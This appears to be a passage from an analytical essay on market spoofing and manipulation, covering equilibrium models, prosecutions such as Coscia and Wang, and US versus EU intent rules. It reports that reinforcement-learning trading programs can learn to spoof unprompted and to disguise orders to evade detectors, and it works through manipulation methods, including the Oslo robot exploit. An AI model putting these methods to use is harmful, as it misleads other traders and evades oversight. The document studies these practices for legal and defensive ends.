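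In *Spoofing in Equilibrium*, Williams and Skrzypacz (2021) proved that this need not happen. In their model, an asset is worth either 1 or −1, with equal probability. A fraction *a* of traders know its value, and the rest buy or sell for other reasons, such as needing cash. A market maker deals with one trader at a time and sets each price equal to the asset's expected value, given the orders so far. The market maker knows exactly how common spoofing is.

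If somebody simply places an order to buy, the market maker reasons that the buyer is informed with probability a, in which case the asset is worth 1. Otherwise the order carries no information about the asset, whose average value is 0. The price is therefore a.

A spoofer who wants to buy first places an order to sell, cancels it, and then buys. To the market maker, this might be one spoofer, or it might be two honest traders, the first of whom had a legitimate reason to cancel. If it is one spoofer, the purchase is as informative as any other and the asset is worth a on average. If it is two honest traders, their opposite orders offset each other and the expected value is 0. The price is then a multiplied by the probability that the orders came from a spoofer:

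price = a × s / (s + ½(1 − s) × c × (1 − a²))

Here s is the fraction of traders who spoof and c is the chance that an honest trader's order gets cancelled. Suppose half of all traders are informed, one in ten is a spoofer (s = 0.1), and honest traders cancel half their orders (c = 0.5). Buying directly costs 0.50, but spoofing first brings the price down to about 0.19. Even if half of all traders were spoofers, the price after spoofing would be only 0.42.

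The formula shows that the spoofer depends on honest cancellations. If c were zero, the market maker would know that every cancelled order was false, and the price would go back to a. But traders cancel nearly all their orders, as the SEC's figures showed. Williams and Skrzypacz point out that high-frequency traders can therefore make a market attractive to spoofers without manipulating anything themselves.

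In the model, spoofing is most common when the share of informed traders is neither very low nor very high. If very few traders are informed, the market maker barely changes its prices in response to an order, so a false one achieves little. If nearly all of them are informed, honest orders almost always go in the same direction, so a sale followed by a purchase is an obvious sign of spoofing. Spoofing becomes less common as the expected penalty rises. It also becomes less profitable as more traders do it, because each cancelled order then has less influence on the market maker.

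Williams and Skrzypacz found that spoofing makes prices less accurate and more volatile, and widens the spread. In one example, where the asset's true value is 1, the gap between the average buying and selling prices is 1.19 with spoofing and 1.08 without. They also showed that a trader can profit by placing a false order for one asset and then trading another with a correlated value, so a regulator who watches each market separately will miss some cases.

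The proof leaves out much of a real exchange. It includes no queue of waiting orders and assumes a spoofer can always cancel in time, so the only cost of spoofing is the penalty. Evidence from real markets supports most of the predictions but is mixed on whether spoofing widens the spread. García Arenas (2025), in *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, reviews a study of Canadian shares which found that spoofing slowed the discovery of accurate prices and raised volatility, but found no strong sign of wider spreads. García Arenas also reviews a study of Taiwanese futures that did find wider spreads.

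### Algorithms that learn to spoof

In all of this work, somebody designed the spoofer. Some earlier research on learning programs also included spoofing among the available actions, so the program only had to learn when to use it. Cartea and colleagues asked whether a market maker's program would learn to spoof without being given such an action.

At each step, the program receives two inputs: how many units it holds, and whether the book is heavy with bids, heavy with offers or balanced. It can place a small order on either side, place a large one that expires before the next step, trade immediately at the going price, or do nothing. Its reward is the change in its wealth, minus a penalty that grows with the square of its holdings and reflects the risk that the share price may move.

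Suppose the program has two units of Cisco to sell. An offer at the best price had a 10% chance of trading within five seconds in a balanced book and an 18% chance in a book heavy with bids. Placing a large bid now can therefore make it easier to sell at the next step. The two orders are a spoof only in sequence, and a program that plans more than one step ahead can find that sequence by maximising its reward.

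Cartea and colleagues proved that this happens under fairly mild conditions. Roughly, if offers are more likely than bids to trade when the book is heavy with bids, and the reverse holds when it is heavy with offers, then the best strategy includes spoofing for some range of the penalty. All six Nasdaq stocks met these conditions. Spoofing became more frequent as the penalty for holding shares got smaller, and less attractive as the spread narrowed.

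This is a theorem about the best strategy in a model, not an observation of a trading firm's program. It applies to any learning method that finds that strategy, but a real program might never find it. The model also makes spoofing fairly easy to learn. In its basic version, a large order always tilts the book, and at most one unit of it can trade. The order also always expires within one step, so the program only has to learn to follow it with an order on the other side.

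The program sometimes spoofed for an unexpected reason. For Amazon, in the case the paper illustrates, spoofing was optimal only when the program was better off if its large bid traded. It could then sell the shares at the higher ask, helped by the tilt its own bid had created. A fill would be a gain instead of a loss, so ℓ would be negative in the break-even condition. For Cisco, a fill sometimes made the program better off and sometimes worse off. García Arenas, one of the paper's authors, now reserves the word "spoofing" for cases where the trader would rather the large order did not trade. The distinction matters for a law that requires intent to cancel, because a program that gains from a fill misleads others in the same way.

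His thesis, which contains the newest version of the model, also relaxes several of the model's assumptions. Manipulation still appeared when trading had a fixed end, when the asset's value drifted in one direction, when orders could be placed at several prices, and when more than one unit of the large order could trade. When there were two learning market makers, they could learn to coordinate. In the 2023 paper, programs that learned while trading against each other either came to exploit each other's false orders, or one spoofed and the other went along with it.

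In simulations, programs have learned to spoof through trial and error. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes an experiment in which a program trained only to make a profit discovered spoofing, provided it could place and cancel limit orders. In another experiment, a program that generated orders learned both to spoof and to make its orders look like legitimate market making. Such disguise may make spoofing less effective, however. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) cites work by Wang and Wellman in which a spoofer adapted to evade a series of improving detectors, but its false orders moved the market less as a result.

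A program that can't cancel orders may still learn to manipulate prices. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, trained one in a simulated market where every order is executed. The program had to start and finish with no holdings, so it could profit only from the way its own trades moved the price. When prices were moderately volatile, it found profitable manipulation from quite limited data and did better than a conventional method that was given the correct equations but had to estimate the numbers in them. The conventional method did better in calm markets, and neither could find anything to exploit in very volatile ones.

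## The record of spoofing prosecutions and the problem of intent

Congress first outlawed spoofing by name in 2010, in section 747 of the Dodd-Frank Act. The section covers futures exchanges and defines spoofing by the trader's "intent to cancel" a bid or offer before it trades. Prosecutors don't have to show that the order moved a price or cost anyone money, but they do have to show what the trader intended when placing it, and exchanges don't record intent.

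### Why the law turns on intent

Congress had no obvious alternative to a ban based on intent. Honest traders cancel nearly all their orders, so a ban on cancelling would have driven out market makers. Banning large orders, or orders on both sides of the book, would also have caught honest traders, because many investors place large orders and market makers keep orders on both sides all day. American law already prohibited manipulating futures prices, but the regulator had to prove that an artificial price existed and that the defendant had caused it. Both were hard to prove when the false bid stood for half a second and prices were constantly changing.

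Traders objected to the new definition too, complaining that its wording could cover many types of legitimate trading, according to Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge*. A fill-or-kill order, for instance, is cancelled unless it trades in full at once, so anyone who places one knows that it may well be cancelled and has arranged for that in advance. The first criminal trial under the statute forced the courts to say how this differs from spoofing.

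### Michael Coscia's decoys

Michael Coscia, a futures trader, commissioned two programs called Flash Trader and Quote Trader and ran them for about ten weeks from August 2011. A jury convicted him in 2015 and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. He appealed to the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, and lost. Judge Kenneth Ripple's opinion for the court, *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), describes one round of Coscia's copper trading order by order.

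Coscia offered five contracts at 32,755, slightly above the market, and then placed large buy orders at 32,740, 32,745 and 32,750. Somebody bought his five contracts. He next bid for five contracts at 32,750 and placed sell orders for 184 contracts at 32,770 and then 32,765. Somebody sold him five, and he cancelled the rest. In about two-thirds of a second, he had earned one tick, the smallest possible price change, on each contract. He did this tens of thousands of times, placed more than 450,000 large orders, and made $1.4 million, or roughly three dollars per large order.

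The programs' designer, Jeremiah Park, gave the most damaging evidence. He testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market, which Park took to mean getting a reaction from other traders' algorithms. The code matched this request. It cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually milliseconds, or once a large order was partly filled or the small order was completely filled. It had no such rule to stop the small orders from trading. When the futures regulator, the CFTC, asked Coscia about this difference before the trial, he replied that the program was simply written that way.

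The order records pointed in the same direction:

| Measure | Coscia's large orders, or his orders overall | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Share that traded, Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% of large orders | 35.61% of his small orders |
| Share that traded, Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% of large orders | About 52% of his small orders |
| Large orders that stood for more than a second | 0.57% | 65% for other high-frequency traders |
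| Average order as a percentage of average trade | 1,592% | 91% to 264% for other traders |

Coscia's lawyers pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, and asked how anyone could tell his intentions from theirs. The best answer is that he canceled his large and small orders at very different rates. John Redman, a compliance director at the Intercontinental Exchange, explained that most traders use one typical order size and cancel at one rate. The exchange found no other trader with Coscia's pattern among those it examined in that period.

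Coscia's main defence was that the orders were real. Anyone could trade against them while they stood, and traders did so thousands of times. The court didn't dispute this but said, borrowing a phrase from the prosecution, that Coscia "confuses illusory orders with an illusion of market movement". In the terms used here, every signal was valid and other traders' programs recorded it correctly, but the fraud lay in the conclusion Coscia meant them to draw.

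Ripple distinguished fill-or-kill orders from spoofing by reasoning that an honest trader cancels because of something that happens after placing the order, whereas a spoofer never wants the order to trade. Coscia's program blurs this distinction because it also waited for events before cancelling. But his three conditions together covered nearly everything that could happen, so the court read them as a standing plan to cancel. A market maker's program may cancel as often and as fast, but its owner is content if the order trades first.

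### Messages, colleagues and failed prosecutions

Few spoofing defendants have hired a programmer who would describe the plan to a jury. For Navinder Sarao, who traded American stock-index futures from his parents' house in west London, the evidence of intent came from his pattern of orders and an email. His program kept several large sell orders a few price levels above the best offer and moved them whenever the market moved, so they added to the visible supply but seldom traded. In the email, he complained to a software developer that other traders kept hitting his "spoofs" and that it was costing him money. Prosecutors linked his orders to the flash crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour, though how much he contributed to it remains in dispute. He pleaded guilty in 2016 and cooperated with prosecutors. In 2020 a judge sentenced him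 to the four months he had already spent in jail and a year of home detention.

In the JPMorgan case, evidence came from two former precious metals traders who pleaded guilty and helped the government. One said he had learned the practice from senior colleagues. In September 2020, the bank settled over hundreds of thousands of orders its traders had placed over eight years, and prosecutors agreed to defer criminal charges. Morgan Lewis (2020) put the settlement at $920 million and called the case the CFTC's largest for spoofing and manipulation. The settlement made up about 70% of the money the agency obtained that year. In 2022, a jury convicted the head of the desk and another trader but acquitted them of the conspiracy charges.

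Prosecutors haven't always used the spoofing statute. A jury convicted James Vorley, a metals trader in Deutsche Bank's London office, of wire fraud, the general crime of defrauding people by electronic means. Maine (2021) reports in *Deutsche Bank spoof schemer sentenced to a year in prison* that he received 12 months and a day. Wire fraud still requires proof of intent to defraud.

The failed prosecution of Andre Flotron, a metals trader at UBS, shows how much depends on the quality of the proof of intent. Flotron placed his orders by hand, so prosecutors had no program to show the jury. They relied on trading records and on former colleagues who said he had spoofed in front of them. The judge had already dismissed most of the charges because the trading had not taken place in Connecticut, where the government brought the case. The remaining charge was conspiracy, which required proof that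 he had agreed with someone to spoof, and the jury acquitted him in April 2018. In the CFTC's civil case, where the standard of proof is lower, the court ordered a $100,000 penalty. Zwirb comments on that outcome in *U.S. District Court Orders Former Precious Metals Trader to Pay Penalty*.

Jitesh Thakkar, a programmer, had built software for Sarao. One function kept an order at the back of the queue by changing its size slightly whenever another order arrived at the same price, and cancelled the order if any part of it traded. Park had done similar work for Coscia and had been a prosecution witness, but prosecutors charged Thakkar as an accomplice. Sarao testified against him. The judge threw out the conspiracy charge for lack of evidence that the two men had agreed on anything unlawful. The jurors then split ten to two in favour of acquittal on the other charges, and the government dropped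 the case in April 2019.

The less directly a person was involved in the trading, the less a program's behaviour proves about that person's intent. A function that avoids trades was strong evidence against Coscia, who had commissioned it and profited from it, but much weaker evidence against a programmer who had written one to a customer's specification.

### The cases of 2026

The two main spoofing cases of 2026 involve traders who tried, in different ways, to keep the false order apart from the genuine one.

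Sidney Lebental ran a desk that traded interest-rate products in the New York office of a global bank. According to the CFTC's *In the Matter of Sidney Lebental*, he placed a genuine order for Treasury bonds, then placed false orders on the opposite side of the market for Treasury bond futures, whose price moves closely with that of the bonds. He cancelled the futures orders after the genuine order had traded. The regulator found about 50 instances between January and September 2019. Lebental settled in May 2026 without admitting or denying the findings, and agreed to a $200,000 penalty and a one-month trading ban.

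Williams and Skrzypacz had warned that regulators could miss spoofing across linked markets. In this case, the CME Group operated both the futures exchange and the platform where Lebental traded bonds. Such spoofing would presumably be harder to detect if competitors operated the two venues.

Mingran Wang, a day trader in California, chose rarely traded American depositary receipts, which are US-traded securities that represent shares in foreign companies. The SEC's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) describes what he did with the receipts of Mabuchi Motor, a Japanese company, over two days in January 2023.

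At 10:16 on the first morning, the lowest offer was $7.38. Wang offered 100 shares at $7.33, which made his offer the lowest in the market, and cancelled it four seconds later. He repeated this at $7.28, $7.23 and so on, and in less than half a minute the lowest offer had fallen to $7.04. He left one false offer standing. He then used a different brokerage and an account in his wife's name to buy 4,400 shares at about $6.87, halfway between the bid and the lowered offer. The next day he placed false bids that raised the best bid from $6.65 to $7.00, then sold all 4,400 shares for between $7.15 and $7.205, making about $1,270.

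Spoofers usually place a very large order to shift the balance of buy and sell orders in the book. Each of Wang's false orders was for only 100 shares, far fewer than he went on to buy. The market was so quiet that his trades were the only ones in Mabuchi's receipts on either day, and in such a market one small offer can set the best price. Whoever sold to him at the midpoint, whether a person or a program, was relying on a price that Wang had set.

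According to Sullivan & Cromwell's (2026) summary of the charges, Wang did this more than 3,000 times in over 150 securities between October 2021 and November 2024. In June 2026 he pleaded guilty to a securities fraud offence that carries up to five years in prison, and agreed to forfeit more than $1.3 million. The court scheduled his sentencing for 30 September. The SEC used general prohibitions on fraud and manipulation because the Dodd-Frank definition applies to futures. It alleged that Wang knew his conduct was wrongful or was reckless in not knowing it.

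Intent was unusually easy to show because Wang told investigators that he had tried "to walk the price up", and they found notes on his computer about pushing down the offer before buying. Without the admission and the notes, the government would have had only a series of tiny cancelled orders at one brokerage and ordinary-looking purchases at another.

### What surveillance can see

Other traders see an anonymous order book, but exchanges and regulators can see which account placed each order, and they need this information to find a spoofer. The evidence against Coscia consisted largely of comparisons between one trader's large and small orders, which nobody could have made from the public book. When a trader splits the scheme between brokerages, as Wang did, an investigator must also know that the accounts are used together.

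The records have to include cancelled orders as well as trades. A list of Wang's trades in Mabuchi would show only a purchase at $6.87 and a sale at $7.15 a day later, which looks like ordinary profitable trading.

Even a full set of records gives only a pattern to look for, and spoofers can learn to avoid it. Wang wrote in his notes that the "most important thing is to hide". He planned to vary the sizes and holding times, trade less often, switch between securities, and buy on real news about the company so that the trading "looks more real". He accepted that trading less often meant "sacrificing gains", and wrote in another note that hiding "requires having some losses!!"

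Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman studied this contest in *Market Manipulation* (2020) using two neural networks. One altered a simulated spoofer's stream of orders to resemble a market maker's. The other was trained to distinguish the altered stream from a real market maker's. The networks trained against each other, so the disguise improved as the detector did. Wang and Wellman then ran the altered orders in a simulated market to measure how far they still moved the price.

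The first network learned to produce streams that looked much like a market maker's and little like the original spoofing, but these streams moved the price less. Mingran Wang described this trade-off in his notes. It suggests that a good detector can reduce the harm from spoofing even if it catches nobody. It is uncertain how far this holds in real markets, because the experiment used simulated orders and one type of market maker, while a real exchange has many honest trading styles for a spoofer to imitate.

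Wang and Wellman's purpose was defensive. A detector trained only on past prosecutions will recognise spoofers like Coscia, while the altered streams provide examples of spoofing that no investigator has yet seen. A spoofer with a copy of the detector could also use the same method.

### Has enforcement deterred anyone?

According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the CFTC brought an average of one spoofing case a year from 2013 to 2016, nine in 2017 and 15 in 2018. It brought eight of the 2018 cases on a single day. Counts that combine spoofing with other manipulation cover a longer period. In *Speech of Enforcement Director James M. McDonald Regarding Enforcement trends*, McDonald (2018) reported about six cases a year for 2009 to 2017 and 26 for fiscal 2018. For later years, the table draws on Morgan Lewis and on the CFTC's *Addendum A* for 2022, *Addendum* for 2023 and its successor for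 2024.

| Fiscal year | Manipulation and spoofing cases | All enforcement cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2017 | About 6 a year | – |
| 2018 | 26 | 83 |
| 2020 | 16 | 113 |
| 2022 | 7 | 82 |
| 2023 | 5 | 96 |
| 2024 | 5 | 58 |

The figures from 2022 onwards also include false reporting, so the real fall is a little steeper than it appears. Reed Smith notes that the CFTC published no annual results for 2021, and it published none for 2025 either.

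The number of cases depends partly on how hard the agency looks. In the year of the 26 cases, it moved its market surveillance staff into the enforcement division and set up a task force on spoofing. It reversed both changes in 2025, when, according to Paul Weiss, it moved the surveillance staff out again, merged nine task forces into two, and disposed of about half of its open enforcement matters. Fewer cases could mean that there was less spoofing, perhaps because the agency made examples of people in 2018 and 2020, but they could also mean that the agency searched less or that spoofers hid better. The totals alone aren't enough to tell which.

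Prosecutions don't show how common spoofing is, because nobody can count the spoofers who were never caught. Five cases could mean ten spoofers if investigators catch half of them, or five hundred if they catch one in a hundred. Spoofers who write down their plans or complain by email about their spoofs are easier to convict, so convicted spoofers are probably more careless than spoofers in general.

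Punishment also arrives late.

| Case | Conduct ended | Sanction | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coscia | October 2011 | Conviction, November 2015 | 4 years |
| Gola and Brims, Citigroup traders | December 2012 | Civil penalties, March 2017 | 4 years 3 months |
| JPMorgan | 2016 | Settlement, September 2020 | About 4 years |
| Lebental | September 2019 | Civil penalty, May 2026 | 6 years 8 months |
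| Mingran Wang | November 2024 | Guilty plea, June 2026 | 1 year 7 months |

Wang's case was the quickest by this measure, but he had started in October 2021 and spoofed for three years before he stopped. For a trading program that places thousands of orders a day, any of these delays is an age. (Coscia had settled civil cases with the American and British regulators in 2013, two years before his conviction.)

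Civil penalties also don't seem to follow the scale of the conduct. The CFTC (2017) found that Stephen Gola and Jonathan Brims had each placed more than 1,000 false orders in Treasury futures, and ordered Gola to pay $350,000 and Brims $200,000. Lebental paid $200,000 for about 50 instances. Brett Falloon and his firm also paid $200,000 in September 2025. *CFTC Sanctions Colorado Trader for Futures Spoofing on CME* (Banares, 2025) reports that the contracts in his false orders outnumbered those in his genuine ones by five to one.

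Some arithmetic shows what a purely financial penalty can do. Let G be the gain from a spoofing scheme, d the chance of a sanction, and F the fine that the spoofer pays on top of giving back the gain. The scheme pays on average if

(1 − d) × G > d × F

If the fine equals the gain, spoofing is profitable unless the authorities catch more than half of all offenders. If the fine is four times the gain, they need to catch more than a fifth. If offenders only have to return their gains, the fine is zero and spoofing is profitable unless they are certain to be caught. Prison changes this calculation, as does a market ban for someone who trades for a living.

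Mingran Wang seems to have made roughly this calculation. In late 2024 or 2025, after one of his brokers had begun asking questions, he made notes that refer to a Wikipedia page on spoofing and cases against other traders. "Worst case is penalty on money?" he wrote, guessing that he might have to give up his 2024 gains and pay something extra. He had stopped trading this way by then, so scrutiny may have deterred him for a time. But in a note from January 2025, he planned to return with larger, less frequent trades timed for volatile days.

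His caution seems to have come more from the broker's questions than from the court cases, which he knew about and discounted. That is one man's reasoning, but it fits a common finding in criminology that the chance of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Sanctions also don't always seem to deter the people who receive them. For example, the CFTC (2023) charged a Texas firm and its head trader with spoofing and with violating an earlier order from the agency.

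### When nobody intended it

In all these cases, a person decided to place orders and cancel them. Cartea and colleagues proved that a market maker's program can end up spoofing by maximising its profit, even if no one instructs it to. If a firm's program did this, prosecutors would lack most of the kind of evidence that convicted Coscia.

No designer would have heard the word "decoy". The code would contain a reward and a method of learning, with no rule for cancelling an order that was about to trade. Staff messages would be about profits and bugs. The order records would look the same as Coscia's, with large orders that almost never traded and small ones that often did. Coscia's records helped show his intent at trial, but these would show only what the program did.

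A behavioural test of intention, such as the one proposed by Ward and colleagues, could still attribute intent to the program. Under that test, the program placed the large order to get a response from other traders if it would not have placed the order when they were certain not to respond. American prosecutors could not use this result, because the statute applies to a "person" and a program can't stand trial. They would have to find the intent in someone at the firm, and Thakkar's case suggests how hard that is even when the person wrote the suspicious function himself.

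If the firm left the program running after an exchange had written to ask about the orders, or after an employee had noticed the pattern, that would begin to look like an intention to spoof. For the earlier period, when the firm didn't know about the pattern, prosecutors might argue that it was reckless, meaning that it ignored an obvious risk. Recklessness can be enough under the fraud provisions that the SEC used against Wang, and under a separate anti-fraud rule for futures, but spoofing itself requires something more under the CFTC's 2013 guidance.

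This discourages firms from checking whether their programs spoof, because finding spoofing would give them the knowledge that could convict them, and a firm that never checks can truthfully say it did not know.

### The European rule

European law starts from the effect of an order. Under Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, an order is manipulative if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, or if it secures a price at an abnormal or artificial level. The definition expressly covers orders that algorithms place and cancel, and doesn't mention intent. Traders have a defence if they show that they had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice that the regulator accepts, so they have the burden of explaining their purpose.

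In case C-445/09, decided in 2011 under an earlier directive with similar wording, the Court of Justice held that a price doesn't have to last for any minimum time to count as "fixed" at an artificial level. The Dutch regulator had acted against the trading firm IMC Securities over a price that stood for about a second, and IMC argued that this was too short. The ruling seems clearly right for markets full of programs, since Coscia needed less than a second for two false moves and two profitable trades.

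Both approaches were applied to Coscia's trades. He had used the same programs on the Intercontinental Exchange in London, and he reached a settlement with the British regulator (Cleary Gottlieb, 2017). At the time, that regulator enforced rules based on the European directive, and the test was whether his orders gave a false or misleading impression. The American criminal case required a seven-day trial about his intent.

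A learning program that spoofs would fit the European definition far more easily, because the regulator could point to the misleading signal and leave the firm to explain it. But this advantage applies only to regulators' fines and bans. The EU's directive on criminal penalties for market abuse only requires member states to criminalize manipulation that is serious and intentional, so a European prosecutor would have much the same problem proving intent as an American one.

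The word "misleading" also brings back some of the difficulty of proving intent, which the rule was meant to avoid. A spoofer's bid and a market maker's identical bid have the same effect on every program that reads the order book. If only the spoofer's bid is misleading, it must be because the market maker was willing to trade and the spoofer wasn't. An effects rule can change who has to prove this and allow a pattern of orders over many days as evidence, but a single order isn't enough to show whether the trader was willing to trade.

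### Proposals for learning programs

Gina-Gail Fletcher argues in *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation* (2021) that the United States should stop requiring proof of intent when an algorithm manipulates a market. She reasons that deterrence depends on a credible threat of punishment, which current law barely provides because a program has no intent in the legal sense and the intent of the people behind it is nearly impossible to prove except in flagrant cases. This also gives anyone who wants to manipulate a market a reason to do it through an algorithm.

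The usual objection is that honest firms would pay for their programs' accidents. Yesha Yadav's *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (2016) makes a version of it, finding all three of the law's standard approaches unsuited to algorithmic trading. Intent is too hard to prove. Negligence requires a standard of reasonable care, which is difficult to set when nobody can foresee a program's errors. Strict liability, which applies however careful a firm was, could punish firms for behaviour they could not have prevented. Market makers might respond by quoting smaller quantities or wider spreads, and other traders would bear the cost.

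How serious this problem is depends on the penalty. It would be unjust to imprison someone for a strategy that a program found by itself, but taking back the profit is much easier to defend. If a program makes $1.4 million by misleading others, its owner has no obvious claim to the money, whatever the owner knew. By the arithmetic above, having to return the gain wouldn't deter a deliberate spoofer who expected to get away with it sometimes, but it would remove most of the owner's reward for not checking what the program does.

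Yavar Bathaee proposed a middle course in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018). He would keep the ordinary tests of intent where people supervise a system closely and can understand how it works, and relax them as the system becomes more independent or more opaque. A firm that chose to run an opaque program without supervision would take on more liability. This would reward firms that watch their programs. But a court would have to decide how opaque a system is, probably with the help of opposing experts, and a trading firm couldn't be sure in advance which standard applied to it.

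Another approach is to require firms to check their programs for spoofing before they start trading. The EU's main statute on trading venues and investment firms already requires this in general terms, since a firm that uses algorithms must have controls to ensure that they can't be used for market abuse. To test for spoofing, the firm could run its program in two simulated markets, one where the other traders react to the order book and one where they ignore it. If the program places large, short-lived orders in the first market but not in the second, it was placing them to make the other traders react.

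A simulation can be wrong about how real traders behave, and a dishonest firm could choose one in which its program appears to do nothing wrong. The test would also miss strategies that appear only after months of learning in the live market, so a firm would have to repeat it. But the test measures something that a firm can observe and a regulator can check, and a firm that skipped it could no longer claim ignorance as a defence.

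## Manipulation with real trades

A spoofer has to cancel the large order before anyone accepts it, and prosecutors can build a case on those cancellations. Other manipulators move a price by actually buying and selling, so they don't have to cancel orders or make a false statement to anyone. Three prosecutions, one in Norway and two in New York, have tested whether using genuine transactions to mislead a program is a crime, and none has produced a conviction that still stands.

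### Why buying to raise a price should fail

Daniel Fischel and David Ross gave the classic argument for leaving such traders alone in *Should the Law Prohibit "Manipulation" in Financial Markets?* (1991). They concluded that manipulation with real trades mostly deters itself because it is unlikely to be profitable. Someone who buys shares to push up the price has to sell them to collect the profit, and selling pushes the price back down. If the sales move the price as much as the purchases did, the manipulator gets back roughly what the shares cost, less the spread and the broker's commission. The manipulator profits only if purchases move the price more than sales do, and usually has no reason to expect that.

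Fischel and Ross also argued that manipulation with real trades can be defined only by the trader's intent. A trader who sells shares to himself creates a record of a sale that never happened, and the law can treat that as an ordinary lie. But someone who buys because a company looks cheap and someone who buys to push up the price can send the exchange identical orders, with identical effects. They held that a real trade is manipulative only if the trader meant to move the price, did not believe it would have moved that way otherwise, and profited from moving it rather than from better information. Courts would sometimes judge this wrongly, and fear of such mistakes would discourage honest traders from trading. Because they also thought there was little harm to prevent, they concluded that the law should not ban manipulation with real trades.

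The argument about profit depends on how the other side responds. In a busy market, thousands of participants set the price, and buying and selling may well move it about equally. If the other side is a single program, it responds however its designer programmed it to.

### A robot that ignored quantities

In late 2007 and early 2008, two Norwegian day traders noticed something odd about the prices of a few thinly traded shares on the Oslo exchange. They didn't know each other and worked separately. The firm Timber Hill ran a trading robot there that acted as a market maker, usually throughout the day. After every trade, the robot moved both its prices, however few shares had changed hands and however many it still had on offer. The case went to Norway's Supreme Court, Norges Høyesterett (2012), whose judgment of 2 May 2012 divides the traders' method into three phases:

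1. The trader bought a fairly large lot at the robot's asking price. The robot responded by raising its bid and its ask.
2. He bought a small number of shares at the new ask, leaving most of the robot's offer untouched. The robot withdrew the remainder and raised both prices again. He repeated this until the robot's bid was well above what he had paid for the large lot.
3. He sold everything back to the robot at its raised bid. The robot lowered its prices as he sold, so the last shares brought in less than the first.

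An example with invented prices shows where the profit came from. Suppose the robot bids 100.00 kroner, asks 100.40, and moves both prices by 0.20 after each trade.

| Trade | Price per share | Robot's next bid | Robot's next ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 100.00 | 100.40 |
| Buy 1,000 shares | 100.40 | 100.20 | 100.60 |
| Buy 10 | 100.60 | 100.40 | 100.80 |
| Buy 10 | 100.80 | 100.60 | 101.00 |
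| Buy 10 | 101.00 | 100.80 | 101.20 |
| Buy 10 | 101.20 | 101.00 | 101.40 |
| Sell 1,000 | 101.00 | 100.80 | 101.20 |
| Sell 40 | 100.80 | 100.60 | 101.00 |

The trader spends 104,436 kroner and receives 105,032, a profit of 596. He loses four kroner on the small purchases, but they raise the price at which he sells the large lot.

This robot moves its prices by 0.20 after each purchase or sale, so it treats the two alike, as Fischel and Ross's argument requires. But the move is the same for ten shares as for a thousand, so the trader can push the price up with small purchases and profit by selling a large lot. If the robot moved its prices by 0.20 per thousand shares, the four small purchases would raise the bid by less than one hundredth of a krone, and the trader would lose about 192 kroner when he sold the large lot. Buying another thousand shares to push the bid higher would increase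 the loss.

Besides the robot's rule, the method needed shares that few other people were trading, because another buyer or seller could disturb the pattern. The trader also had to complete the sequence quickly, often within a few minutes, and he sometimes lost money. The method also worked in reverse. The trader made a large sale, pushed the price down with several small sales, and then bought at the lower price.

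Prosecutors charged one trader with 42 instances and the other with 30. Before brokers' fees, they gained 243,000 and 156,442 kroner respectively, or between 5,000 and 6,000 kroner per instance. The exchange's surveillance software issued several alerts, and on 14 March 2008 the head of surveillance halted trading in one of the shares because its price was swinging so much.

### What all five judges accepted

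The Oslo district court convicted both men in 2010. It gave them suspended sentences of 120 and 90 days and confiscated 165,000 and 105,000 kroner. The appeal court acquitted them a year later, and the prosecution took the case to the Supreme Court.

Norwegian law followed the European directive of the time, which, like the later regulation, banned both misleading signals and artificial prices. The traders argued that they had given no false information and lacked the financial power to force a price on anyone. But all five judges found that their conduct fell under both parts of the ban.

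Judge Bergljot Webster, who wrote the leading opinion, noted that the rules focus on a trade's effect because legislators had expected purpose to be hard to prove. But she relied on purpose to distinguish these trades from the much honest trading that also aims to profit from short-term price movements. An ordinary speculator tries to exploit a price movement, while these traders made their small purchases to create one. This supports Fischel and Ross's claim about definitions, since even a judge applying an effects-based rule needed to know what the trades were for.

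The court's expert witnesses said that a rational participant who watched the pattern repeat would understand what was happening, because nobody who wanted the shares would pay a higher price while cheaper ones were still on offer. Webster answered that only a trained observer would notice this, partly because others could not tell that one person was behind all the trades. She also found it no defence that the trades were real and that the men could lose money on them.

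Webster treated a price as normal if it resulted from ordinary supply and demand. These prices came from the robot's automatic response, so she thought it natural to call them artificial.

### Why three of them acquitted

Norwegian criminal law recognises a general exception for conduct that a statute's wording covers but the legislature did not mean to punish. Webster gave two examples of trading that would be illegal without this exception. An investor who wants many shares may place only small orders, to keep others from noticing the demand and raising the price. A respected investor may buy a share knowing that admirers will follow, then sell once they have driven up the price. Both mislead other traders, but prosecutors don't charge anyone for either.

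Webster decided, "with doubt", that the robot's two opponents deserved the same exception. Judges Endresen and Falkanger agreed. Judge Tønder dissented, joined by Judge Tjomsland. They accepted that an exception might exist beyond the one written into the statute, but thought courts should apply it narrowly because Norway had adopted common European rules.

| Point | Majority | Dissent |
|---|---|---|
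| Purpose | The traders clearly meant to manipulate the price and had no worthy aim, which counts against them | They created artificial prices only to profit from them, which can't be a legitimate reason |
| Benefit to the market | Timber Hill stopped its irrational price changes, so the market became more efficient | They exploited the flaw for months, when they could have reported it to the regulator |
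| Openness | They acted openly and gave no incorrect information | "Full openness" is a doubtful description |
| Opinion in the trade | The experts and many market participants accepted the practice | Only the regulator can approve a market practice, and it had not done so |
| Harm | They were small traders who caused brief price swings | Volume is irrelevant when someone does this as a business |

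Webster's reasoning about harm is hard to follow. She said when discussing the wording of the ban that the activity could have led others to believe there was special interest in the shares, but when she turned to the exception, she accepted the experts' view that others had received no such signal, because the traders seldom bought everything on offer at the best price. Tønder mentioned that the head of derivatives at the bank DnB NOR had contacted the exchange several times, and that swings in one of the shares had affected the bank's own products. This suggests that the robot was not the only one to respond, though it doesn't prove a loss.

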